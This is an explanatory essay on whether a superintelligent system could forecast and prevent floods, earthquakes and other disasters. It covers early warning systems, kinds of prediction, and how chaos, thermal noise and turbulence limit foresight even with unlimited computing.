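# Could a superintelligent system predict and prevent physical disasters?

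## What does it mean to predict and prevent a disaster?

Predicting a disaster means trying to say in advance when, where and how severely a storm, flood, earthquake or industrial accident will strike. Preventing one means keeping such an event from killing people and wrecking what they depend on, through measures such as embankments, evacuations, building codes and rules about where people may settle. Meteorologists, seismologists, engineers and emergency managers have long worked on both, with uneven results. Weather services can usually forecast a storm a few days ahead, but seismologists cannot predict the date of an earthquake.

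Some people who think about artificial intelligence expect that a superintelligence would close such gaps, and others doubt it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, that must still obey the laws of physics. No existing AI system fits this definition, but it is useful because any limit on such a superintelligence is also a limit on everything less intelligent. If a superintelligence could foresee a flood, though, it would not follow that any particular machine could.

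### Hazard and disaster

Specialists distinguish hazards from disasters. The United Nations' *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. A disaster is the serious disruption that follows when a hazardous event affects people and property that are in its path (exposure) and susceptible to harm (vulnerability), in a community with limited means of coping. A flood across an empty plain is therefore a hazard but not a disaster, because no people or property are in its path.

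The earthquakes in southern Türkiye on 6 February 2023 show the difference. Two shocks, of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5, struck nine hours apart. Gurbuz and Cengiz, in *Structural damages during the February 06, 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquakes in Turkey*, report more than 50,000 deaths and 40,000 collapsed buildings. Turner (2024), in *After the earthquakes*, cites a study by Binici and colleagues reporting that about 97% of the collapsed buildings in Kahramanmaraş dated from before a major revision of the seismic code in 1997. Many older buildings were brittle. Mustafa Erdik, an Istanbul professor of civil engineering, told Turner that the damage to such buildings is almost binary, because they stay intact until the shaking reaches a certain strength and then collapse. Modern codes require ductility, the ability to bend without breaking, which engineers get from good concrete reinforced with steel.

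Hospitals are a closer comparison. Some in the region stand on base isolators, flexible pads of rubber and lead that can cut the shaking in a building by a factor of five or six, and Erdik told Turner that these hospitals did especially well. *The resilience of medical facilities during the Kahramanmaras Earthquake* (2024) describes inspections of seven hospitals seven weeks after the earthquakes, which found that some without isolators had partly or wholly collapsed.

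This was not a controlled comparison, because soft sediment under Hatay, another badly hit province, amplified the shaking there, and so two buildings in the same earthquake did not always shake the same way. Turner also does not say what share of all buildings in Kahramanmaraş were old, so the 97% cannot measure how much safer the newer ones were. Some modern buildings fell too. The Rönesans Rezidans, a block from 2011, collapsed completely, which Turner attributes to flaws in its architectural design, since its materials were probably up to standard. Even so, the strength of the earthquakes does not by itself explain who died. The slipping fault was the hazard, but the disaster also required occupied buildings that could not withstand the shaking.

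### From foresight to safety

Several steps separate knowing about a hazard from being safe from it. Suppose a town lies on a river that starts in hills some way upstream. Gauges and rain radar measure river levels and rainfall. Forecasters use a model to estimate from these readings how high the water will rise at the town bridge and when. An official then has to warn the townspeople in words they understand and through a channel that reaches them. The townspeople have to act in the time they have, and the embankments and houses have to withstand whatever water arrives.

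The United Nations report groups most of these steps into the four parts of an early warning system: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and preparedness to respond. It adds that failure in one part could cause the whole system to fail. For example, even a perfect forecast saves nobody if it reaches local officials too late for them to act.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps before the water arrives (observing, modelling, forecasting, warning, acting) succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others. All five then succeed in 0.9⁵ of floods, or about 59%. If modelling and forecasting became perfect, the figure would rise to 0.9³, or about 73%. In more than a quarter of floods, the town would still get no benefit from its warning system, because a gauge was missing, the message did not get through, or people could not or would not leave.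 Withstanding the water does not depend on these steps, since a sound embankment protects the town even if they all fail.

Reasoning power would help most directly with modelling and forecasting. Heninger and Johnson identify prediction as a skill in which a superintelligence would probably have an unusually large advantage, compared with skills that require dexterity. It would help less directly with the other steps. It could work out where to put the next river gauge or design a cheaper embankment, but a crew would still have to install the gauge and the council would still have to fund the embankment.

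Even a correct warning can come too late. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the event, and how much is enough depends on how long the response takes. If a town needs six hours to evacuate its riverside streets, two hours' warning is too short for that, but it is plenty for carrying a sick neighbour upstairs.

Earthquakes give the shortest lead times. The United States Geological Survey's explainer *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* defines "early warning" as an alert sent after an earthquake has started, to places the shaking has not yet reached. The alert gives people there seconds to tens of seconds, which is enough time to get under a table. This lead time comes entirely from detecting the earthquake quickly, since nobody has predicted it.

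### Four things called prediction

The river town could receive at least four kinds of statement that people call "predictions", and a claim that is plausible for one kind can be hopeless for another.

| Kind | What the town might hear | What the town can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | "The river will reach 6.2 metres at the bridge at 4 a.m. on Thursday." | Clear particular streets on a particular night |
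| Probabilistic forecast | "There is a 70% chance that the river will pass 6 metres between Wednesday and Friday." | Weigh the cost of preparing against the chance of needing to |
| Long-run hazard estimate | "A flood above 6.5 metres has a 1% chance of happening in any given year." | Set the height of the embankment; decide where to allow houses |
| Failure analysis | "If water runs over the embankment, it will scour the landward side and open a breach. The pumps will then stop, because their switchboard is in a basement." | Change the design |

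In the strict sense, a prediction must include a date. For earthquakes, USGS requires the date and time, the location and the magnitude. This excludes statements that are sure to come true, such as that a magnitude 4 earthquake will happen somewhere in the United States within 30 days.

A probabilistic forecast is a weaker claim than a prediction. *Forecasts and predictions, what's the difference?* (Jack, 2018), written for the New Zealand monitoring service GeoNet, defines a forecast as the chance that an earthquake of a certain size could happen in an area over a period, and a prediction as a statement that it will. *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes*, from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, compares earthquake forecasts to weather forecasts, where a 60% chance of rain on Saturday is also a 40% chance of no rain. One dry Saturday therefore doesn't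 prove the forecaster wrong, but the forecasts can be tested by checking whether rain falls on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, over many such days.

Long-run hazard estimates cover years or decades. A "1-in-100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening each year, though the name misleads people into thinking it comes once a century. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house in the flood zone has about a 26% chance of at least one such flood (1 − 0.99³⁰), if the years are independent. For earthquakes, USGS gives a 60% probability of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area within 30 years, which would be about 3% a year if the chance were the same every year. Most such figures come from the average rate of past events. Where a fault has no useful record, seismologists can estimate how fast slip builds up along it. For instance, a fault that stores 8 millimetres a year takes 375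 years to store 3 metres. Engineers can use these figures to design a bridge to last for decades, but drivers can't use them to decide whether to cross it on a particular day.

In failure analysis, an engineer works out what would happen to a structure under a certain load. This doesn't require knowing when the load will arrive, or often even how likely it is. Evan Reis, who directs the U.S. Resiliency Council, told Turner that the collapses in Türkiye largely confirmed what engineers already knew. Brittle concrete buildings did badly, and so did those with a "soft story", an open ground floor for shops or parking that gives way under the floors above. California may have as many as 17,000 old, brittle concrete buildings. Engineers can describe how these are likely to fail, and can strengthen them, without knowing when the next earthquake will come.

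### Three ways to prevent harm

A town can stop a hazard, move people out of its way, or build so that people and property withstand it. An upstream reservoir that holds back the peak of a flood stops all or most of the hazard. That option exists only where people can physically control the process, and nobody has found a way to stop a fault from slipping. Moving people can mean evacuating them for one night or permanently banning houses in the lowest streets. Building to withstand the hazard includes embankments, raised floors and ductile concrete.

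The United Nations report uses "prevention" for measures meant to avoid harm completely and "mitigation" for those meant to lessen it. Most of what people call preventing a disaster is mitigation in this sense, and according to the report, the effects of natural hazards often cannot be prevented fully. The report calls the risk that remains after effective measures "residual risk", and a town has to keep its rescue services to deal with it.

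Different ways of preventing harm need different kinds of foresight. An evacuation needs a dated prediction, or at least a probabilistic forecast, with enough lead time. A reservoir operator also needs forecasts, to know when to make room for floodwater. Banning construction or strengthening a house requires only a long-run estimate of how severe the hazard can get and an analysis of how the structure would fail.

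Good building standards can protect people from an earthquake that no one foresaw. In September 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Christchurch, New Zealand, on an unknown fault, and no one died. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti that January had killed over 200,000 people. The Royal Society of New Zealand's *The Darfield Earthquake*, published in November 2010, credits decades of research into how buildings behave when the ground shakes, and the construction standards that resulted. It also credits some luck, since the earthquake struck at 4.35 on a Saturday morning and masonry fell into empty streets. NZHistory's *Magnitude 7.1 earthquake rocks Canterbury* attributes the lack of deaths mostly to the hour. In February 2011, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck much closer to the city in the middle of a working day and killed 185 people, so the September result overstates how much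 protection the standards gave.

Somebody also has to decide in advance how strong an event a safeguard should withstand. This doesn't require knowing when the event will happen, but it does require an estimate of its strength. If that estimate is too low, a building may fail even though the builder followed the rules. Gurbuz and Cengiz found that in certain places in Türkiye, the shaking in 2023 exceeded the values that engineers design for.

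### Two kinds of uncertainty

A bystander watching a coin toss can do no better than give heads a 50% chance. A high-speed camera, with a computer quick enough to work out the coin's spin and height, can predict the result before the coin lands. The toss is the same in both cases and only the information differs. The bystander's uncertainty is epistemic, which means that more data or better reasoning could remove it.

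Irreducible uncertainty is uncertainty that no observer bound by physical law could remove. Heninger and Johnson list several sources of small errors in a forecast: instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding, and outside forces act on a system that the forecaster has treated as isolated. Better equipment and methods can shrink some of these errors, but others will remain, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. That uncertainty is far too small to matter for a coin already in flight, but it can matter in a chaotic system, where small differences grow exponentially.

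Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced by reasoning or by observation, and a superintelligence by definition has an unlimited supply only of reasoning. Without the camera's pictures, it is in much the same position as the bystander. The river town faces uncertainties of every sort. Forecasters may be making poor use of gauge readings they already have, which a better reasoner could correct at once. The rain that will fall on one hillside a month from now may be partly impossible for any observer to predict. An animal may have dug a burrow deep inside the embankment, and no amount of thought about the river will reveal it, though an afternoon's survey with ground-penetrating radar might.

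## Why might greater intelligence bring foresight of disasters?

The argument that a superintelligence would foresee disasters, and so prevent them, needs five premises:

1. Hazards follow physical laws.
2. Human forecasts fall short of what those laws allow.
3. Greater intelligence would close the gap.
4. The better forecasts would come early enough to act on.
5. People or machines would then act.

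If all five premises are true of a particular hazard, a superintelligence could prevent much of the harm that hazard causes. If any premise is false, better forecasting won't prevent that much harm, though a superintelligence might still help in another way. The premise that hazards follow physical laws is a general assumption of science. The other four are empirical claims, and they could all be true of floods but mostly false of earthquakes.

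### What advocates have claimed

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much broader claim than this argument does. He finds it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence couldn't solve or at least help to solve, and he lists disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also expects it to reduce other existential risks (threats to humanity's long-term survival), such as war or terrorism with advanced nanotechnology, though he doesn't mention storms or earthquakes. His reasoning relies little on forecasting. He expects a superintelligence to do research far better than people can, and so to develop powerful technologies quickly.

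*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly claims that a superintelligence could reduce most existential risks, and emphasises synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Some people extend the idea to asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, but the remedies they propose are protective technologies and settlements in space. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The condition includes 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other tragedies, along with an existential risk that new technologies seem likely to increase.

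A superintelligence that only made buildings stronger would still be helping, so these claims are hard to refute by pointing to limits on prediction. That also means they give little support to the idea that it would see disasters coming.

### Physical laws and Laplace's intelligence

The classic source for that idea is the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In a passage from 1814 that Heninger and Johnson quote, he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all this data. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to such an intelligence and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace had astronomy in mind, where a few laws let people calculate past and future states of the solar system. He thought even this success gave only a feeble idea of such an intelligence, and that the human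 mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

Laplace's intelligence knows the laws of nature, has a complete description of the world and can do the calculations. A superintelligence is sure to have only the ability to calculate. It might discover laws that people have missed, but it would still depend on imperfect measurements. The rain above a river town obeys physical laws, for example, but a forecaster has to start from a few gauges and a radar picture. Heninger and Johnson reply to Laplace that even if exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system gives a roughly correct forecast only for a limited time.

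Industrial accidents are harder to predict because they also depend on what people do. The water cooling a reactor obeys well-known physics, but an operator may open or close the wrong valve. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. They present this as a conjecture, since researchers have found chaos in single neurons and small networks but don't know how much it affects the behaviour of a whole person.

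### Headroom above human forecasters

The second premise is that people forecast worse than they could. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses "headroom" to mean the difference between human ability and the best possible ability, and illustrates it with three games. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has a lot, and computers have played it better than the best human since 1997. Pinball has little headroom for planning shots, because no intelligence could work out where the ball will go after more than a few bounces.

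Heninger and Johnson give several reasons why people expect plenty of room to improve on human performance in nearly everything. It would be suspicious if humans were close to the maximum possible intelligence. AI systems already outperform people at some tasks. And if the world is as predictable as Laplace suggested, a sufficiently intelligent system should be able to exploit its regularities in any field. These are reasonable grounds for expecting improvement somewhere, but they don't show how much is possible in forecasting floods or earthquakes. A computer's success at chess is weak evidence that it could predict earthquakes, because chess players can see the whole board, while forecasters can't directly observe a fault ten kilometres underground.

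A more direct test is to give two forecasting methods the same observations. If the new method does better, its better reasoning has recovered information that the old one missed. If no method does better, people may be close to the limit, or may not have found the right method yet. The long improvement in short-range weather forecasts, which Heninger and Johnson also note, shows that earlier forecasters were below the limit, but it doesn't show how much further forecasts can improve.

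### Would intelligence close the gap?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a mostly optimistic essay about what AI could achieve, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. The marginal return on an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he argues that a project lacking some other input may likewise gain little from more intelligence. He has in mind an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, which is still weaker than the superintelligence Heninger and Johnson define.

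Amodei lists five limiting factors and calls the list a guess. The examples in the last column apply them to the river town.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | In the river town |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | A crew needs months to raise the embankment |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more results from particle accelerators | A tributary has no gauge |
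| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict the motion of three bodies under gravity far ahead in the general case | Next month's rain on one hillside |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have to meet legal requirements | Some residents refuse to leave |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | The floodwater has to go somewhere |

Missing data and intrinsic complexity are the factors most relevant to whether intelligence would improve forecasts. According to a footnote in Amodei's essay, errors in a chaotic system grow so fast that even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead, and measurement errors may reduce that gain. Amodei concedes this even though he expects AI to speed up major discoveries in biology tenfold or more.

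Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these factors over time, for example by helping to build a larger accelerator. A superintelligence might likewise invent a river gauge so cheap that a town could put one on every stream. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one commenter doubts that anyone could confidently rule out ways to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks. Amodei would probably agree, so the disagreement is largely about how long it would take. The limit on chaotic systems is different, because better gauges postpone the point at which a forecast fails but don't remove it.

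Amodei also suggests judging whether a lack of intelligence delayed a past discovery by asking whether people could have made it earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, a method of editing genes, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. More insight might have saved much of that time. The same question applies to disasters. If the readings before a flood were enough to predict that the river would overflow, a better forecaster could have given a warning. Greater intelligence would have helped much less if the rain that caused the flood fell where there was no gauge or radar. In Türkiye, engineers already knew how brittle concrete buildings would fail, so the occupants mainly needed somebody to strengthen or replace the buildings.

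### Would forecasts come in time, and would anyone act?

The benefit of extra warning time depends on how long the response takes. If a town needs six hours to evacuate its riverside streets, extending the warning from two hours to four still leaves too little time, while extending it from five to seven leaves enough. A modest improvement in forecasting can therefore save many lives or almost none, so whether the fourth premise is true has to be settled separately for each hazard and place.

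The AI that Amodei describes could give people instructions and control existing equipment through a computer. For example, it could open a reservoir's gates without waiting for an official to read a message, but only if people had built the reservoir, fitted it with remote controls and let the AI use them. In a town without a reservoir, the AI would depend on residents being willing and able to leave.

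Economists have a model for situations like this, in which intelligence and physical work each need the other. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. When the two complement each other, adding more intelligence while physical capacity stays fixed brings smaller and smaller gains. In a simple case of such a model, output is

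Y = 2 / (1/P + 1/I),

where P is physical capacity and I is intelligence. With both equal to 1, output is 1. If I rises to 10, output rises to about 1.8, and if I rises to 1,000, output is just under 2. However large I becomes, output never exceeds 2 unless P grows as well.

Kording and Marinescu wrote about wages and economic growth, and the saturation depends on their assuming that intelligence can't easily replace physical work. If it can, output in their model can keep growing as AI expands. Both situations occur in disaster protection. A good enough flood map can replace some concrete flood defences by showing a council where people shouldn't build. But once houses stand in the flood zone, a crew still has to raise them, even with a good map.

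### The case for a low ceiling

Heninger and Johnson's main argument concerns tasks with a "low ceiling", which even a superintelligence couldn't do very well. If a system is chaotic and some uncertainty about its present state is unavoidable, no amount of intelligence can predict its detailed behaviour beyond a certain time. A superintelligence might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people do, for example by estimating how often a certain coast will flood even though it can't say when. In some chaotic systems, however, even the statistics change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson also admit that most systems people care about are messier than textbook examples, which makes a ceiling harder to prove.

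*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, argues that superintelligent machines may be only minimally more capable than humans, if at all. One of its demonstrations uses a simple chaotic equation to forecast an object's position. If the starting position is measured to within a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast goes badly wrong after about 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more precise delays this to only 74 seconds.

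The paper also describes an experiment in which Stockfish, a chess program, looked for the best move in each of 100 middle-game positions. The experimenters varied how many possible positions Stockfish examined and checked whether its choice was among the top three moves from a much longer search. Stockfish was as likely to find one of those moves after examining about 8 million positions as after examining about a billion, so more computing power brought little improvement past a certain point.

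The chess result is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks, because the standard of perfection was Stockfish's own longer search. The paper reports that another program, AlphaZero, beat Stockfish decisively in a 1,000-game match. Returns to one method had flattened while a different method could still do much better, and the same could be true of a forecasting method that seems to have stopped improving. Small advantages can also matter a great deal. The paper itself estimates that a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

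In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman consider whether an AI could defeat humans through elaborate strategies. They argue that superior information processing helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. A sophisticated weather model is more accurate than a simple one over the next few days, but at long range neither does better than a rough rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect politics and business to work similarly, though they say they haven't proved it.

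Barak and Edelman's evidence includes scores from Swedish men's army entrance examinations. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, and mayors 6.2. From these scores, they infer that cognitive skill matters less in jobs that require long-term decisions. AI Impacts notes that the scores would look the same if companies and voters were trading some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma. It adds that the argument is a reason to expect a smaller advantage for superintelligence than people might expect, but doesn't show that the advantage is close to zero. The scores also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

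AI Impacts also argues that a time horizon should account for how chaotic a system is. The slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle, which drives earthquakes, may be chaotic, but small differences would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow substantially. Chaos in the mantle therefore doesn't limit forecasts for the next century in practice, although earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons.

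Barak and Edelman count designing a cheap bridge that can carry a certain amount of traffic as a short-term goal rather than a long-term one, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds the bridge. If Barak and Edelman are right, greater intelligence would help more with designing a bridge that survives a flood than with predicting floods years ahead.

### Does the ceiling argument prove too much?

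Humans make plans that work because much of the world is regular enough to predict. Some people use chaos to argue that a superintelligence couldn't be much more capable than humans. In simplified form, their reasoning is that plans require predictions and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, so a superintelligence is impossible. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the same reasoning would show that humans are impossible too.

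To rescue the argument, its supporters would have to claim that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities. According to the essay, this is very difficult to show. The claim would have to be consistent with how much progress people still expect from human science. Supporters would also have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system, such as vibrating a double pendulum so that it stays upright.

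This is a good reply to anyone who argues that superintelligence would add little because chaos is common. It works less well against Heninger and Johnson, who say that there are undoubtedly many tasks with ample headroom. They claim that certain predictions are impossible for everyone, so pointing out that humans can't make them either is no objection. The essay accepts that nobody can predict the weather more than two weeks ahead. A superintelligence could far surpass people and still be unable to name the day of a storm next year. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which draws on research into human expertise, takes roughly this position, arguing that the limits to prediction are real but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

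Heninger and Johnson argue soundly that intelligence can't provide unlimited foresight in a chaotic system. But this doesn't show that today's forecasts of any particular hazard are close to the limit. The stronger claim that superintelligence would barely outperform people depends on assuming something like that in general, and their critics have shown that chaos alone can't justify this assumption. The critics also see no principled reason to expect that few regularities remain to be found, but they give no evidence that many remain in the hazards that kill people, or that existing instruments could reveal them.

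Greater intelligence might not be enough to predict earthquakes. AI Impacts attributes the difficulty of predicting them partly to how hard it is to measure what is happening inside a fault. Seismologists' existing records might contain a warning sign that a superintelligence would recognise, but they might equally contain none.

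## How does chaos limit prediction, even with unlimited computing?

Even a forecaster who knows every relevant law and has unlimited computing power must start from measurements that are slightly wrong. Often the error stays small. If someone misjudges a train's starting position by a metre, the forecast of its position an hour later is also wrong by about a metre. In a chaotic system the error multiplies, and how fast it multiplies determines how far ahead anyone can predict.

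### The exponential law

Suppose that an error grows at a rate proportional to its own size. An initial error d₀ then becomes, after a time t,

d(t) = d₀·e^(λt).

The constant λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of a chaotic system as one with a positive λ. The exponent is a long-run average, because errors grow faster in some states than in others. The law holds only while the error is small. The error stops growing once the forecast and the real system differ as much as two states picked at random.

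Let D be the largest error that a user of the forecast can tolerate. The forecast fails at the time T when d₀·e^(λT) = D, and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ)·ln(D/d₀).

Better measurement makes d₀ smaller, but prediction time depends only on the logarithm of d₀. Cutting the error to a tenth adds about 2.3 Lyapunov times (ln 10), however good the measurement already was. Gaining ten Lyapunov times requires measuring about 22,000 times more precisely, and gaining another ten requires the same improvement again. For the chaotic equation in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a millionfold improvement in precision added 25 seconds of prediction, which implies a Lyapunov time of about 1.8 seconds.

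Unlimited computing would reduce rounding errors and allow a more detailed model, but it wouldn't make measurements of the starting conditions more precise.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through a case simple enough to calculate by hand, in which a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is at least 5 cm.

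Two balls head for the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at angles that differ by at least d/R. Each ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so after the bounce their paths diverge by twice that difference, or at least 2d/R. The balls then travel at least L before the next collision, by which time they are at least (2L/R)·d apart. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

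If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, it grows to only 0.04 mm after eight bounces, which would be hard to see. After 12 bounces it is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would add about four bounces (ln 1000 / ln 5) to the prediction. Doubling the horizon to 24 bounces would require an initial error 244 million times smaller, thousands of times less than the width of a proton. The real game is even harder to predict because it also involves friction, spring-loaded bumpers and uncertainty in the ball's velocity, which Heninger leaves out.

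### How small can the initial error be?

For now, imprecise instruments and manufacturing limit prediction. Heninger points out that imperfections in the ball, the disks and the launcher are much larger than an atom. A superintelligence could design better cameras and smoother balls, which would let it predict a few more bounces than people can.

Heat sets a minimum level of noise that engineering can't fully remove. The molecules of any warm object are always moving, and air molecules constantly strike the ball from all sides. This noise continues after the forecast starts, so even a perfect measurement of the starting position wouldn't include it.

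Quantum mechanics would limit prediction even in a perfectly cold, empty room. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that nobody can place a pinball more precisely than the width of an atom, and that no intelligence can therefore predict its path beyond 12 bounces.

That overstates the quantum uncertainty. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) calculates the smallest possible combined uncertainty in position and velocity for colliding objects. For a billiard ball crossing a metre at walking pace, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, two million times less than the width of an atom. If a pinball had the same uncertainty, the limit would be about 21 bounces. Heat would probably make the forecast fail sooner, because the atoms in the surface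 of each disk vibrate by much more than this uncertainty. Heninger's limit of 12 bounces is therefore not fundamental, but his main conclusion still holds, because a starting error two million times smaller adds only nine bounces.

Albrecht and Phillips also estimated the number of collisions before quantum uncertainty determines which object hits which. They got about 25 for bumper cars and 8 for billiard balls, which travel further between collisions relative to their size. For molecules of air or water, the estimate was less than one. A nitrogen molecule's path is uncertain by more than the molecule's width before its first collision.

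They apply this to a coin toss. The nerve signals that trigger a toss vary in timing by about a thousandth of a second, which they attribute to the random motion of molecules. For a coin thrown at 5 metres per second, that variation changes the number of turns by about half a turn, which is enough to change the result. If they are right, nobody could predict the toss before the hand moves, although someone with a fast camera could predict it once the coin is in the air. They offer this as a plausibility argument and concede that they have no doubt neglected significant factors.

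Treating the pinball itself as a quantum object wouldn't make its path predictable. In Heninger's account, the ball becomes a small packet of waves that spreads at the same rate as the ordinary error. After a dozen or so bounces, the packet covers the whole table, so the calculation gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

### From molecules to gusts of wind

Turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid, is where physicists have most closely studied how fast microscopic noise grows to visible sizes. Large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, smooths out the motion. Each eddy has a turnover time, roughly the time it takes to rotate once, which is shorter for smaller eddies. The Reynolds number, Re, is the speed of the flow times its size, divided by its viscosity. A larger Re means a wider range of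 eddy sizes.

In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues asked whether thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules, could by itself make large eddies unpredictable. They used values typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, where the Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent a flow is, is about 230 million. Full simulations that include thermal noise could reach a Reynolds number of only about 500, so they used a "shell model", a simplified set of equations with a single number for the motion at each size of eddy. They ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the thermal noise.

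The runs drifted apart slowly at first, and then exponentially once chaos in the smallest eddies took hold. After that, the differences spread to larger and larger eddies. For eddies of size ℓ above about 10 cm, the time this took was

t = 3.4·ε^(−1/3)·ℓ^(2/3),

where ε is the rate at which a kilogram of air turns its motion into heat. With their value for ε, the formula gives about 2 seconds for an eddy the size of a coffee mug, 10 seconds for one a metre across and 17 minutes for one a kilometre across. The direct effect of thermal noise on the eddies they examined was tens of thousands of times too small to explain the differences, so the flow itself must have amplified it.

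The formula doesn't include the strength of the noise. This is characteristic of spontaneous stochasticity, in which large eddies remain random even as the noise that triggers them becomes negligible. In such a flow, better measurements soon stop extending how far ahead we can predict. This limit is stricter than the logarithmic one, and it is important for weather.

In principle, a forecaster could restore the logarithmic law by making the initial error smaller than the motion of the smallest eddies, but Valadão and colleagues show why nobody could do this in practice. The Lyapunov exponent in turbulence is roughly √Re divided by the turnover time of the largest eddies. With the atmospheric figures above, √Re is about 15,000, so extending the forecast by one turnover time, about five minutes, would require shrinking the initial error by a factor of e^15,000, a number with more than 6,500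 digits. Thermal noise would prevent the error from getting anywhere near that small.

Small disturbances also grow rapidly in other simulations. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) describes a simplified flow in which thermal noise reached the large scales within about 0.3 turnover times. That is sooner than in Bandak's model, but the two models differ too much to compare their figures directly. *Noise-expansion cascade* (2024) reports a simulation in which adding a disturbance of size 10⁻⁴⁰ changed the symmetry of the whole flow. Exponential growth makes this less surprising, because an error takes only 92 Lyapunov times to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰.

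A real butterfly might affect the weather less than these results suggest. When Valadão and colleagues disturbed only the smallest motions in a shell model, viscosity first shrank the disturbance, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. By the time the disturbance began to grow exponentially, it could be too small to distinguish from the thermal noise in the air.

None of this demonstrates spontaneous stochasticity in a real fluid. According to *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025), nobody had tested for it in the full three-dimensional equations of fluid motion, even on a computer. In *Beyond chaos* (2025), Eyink and Goldenfeld review laboratory attempts to observe a related effect by tracking particles that start close together, and judge the evidence inconclusive.

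The closest experiment used a wind tunnel at Modane in France. In *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) adopted a method from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, because no one can start a turbulent flow twice from the same state. They searched a record of 25 million wind-speed readings for moments that looked alike, and checked how quickly the readings that followed diverged. The differences grew exponentially at first, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. At short delays a closer match led to a smaller difference, but at long delays the closeness of the match had no effect. This agrees with the theory. However, the probe measured one component of the wind at one point, and most of the analysis matched only three readings in a row, so two moments that looked alike at the probe could have been quite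 different elsewhere in the tunnel. The experiment also couldn't separate thermal noise from larger disturbances.

### Chaotic for how long?

Knowing that a system is chaotic helps a forecaster very little without the Lyapunov time. The table compares four systems. The values for turbulence are theoretical estimates, accurate only to an order of magnitude, and the planetary value is the one astronomers usually quote.

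| System | Lyapunov time | Time for a tiny error to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eddies in the Modane wind tunnel | 0.0002 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Smallest eddies in the air near the ground | 0.02 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Pinball between three disks | 0.6 bounces | 4 bounces |
| Orbits of the inner planets | 5 million years | 35 million years |

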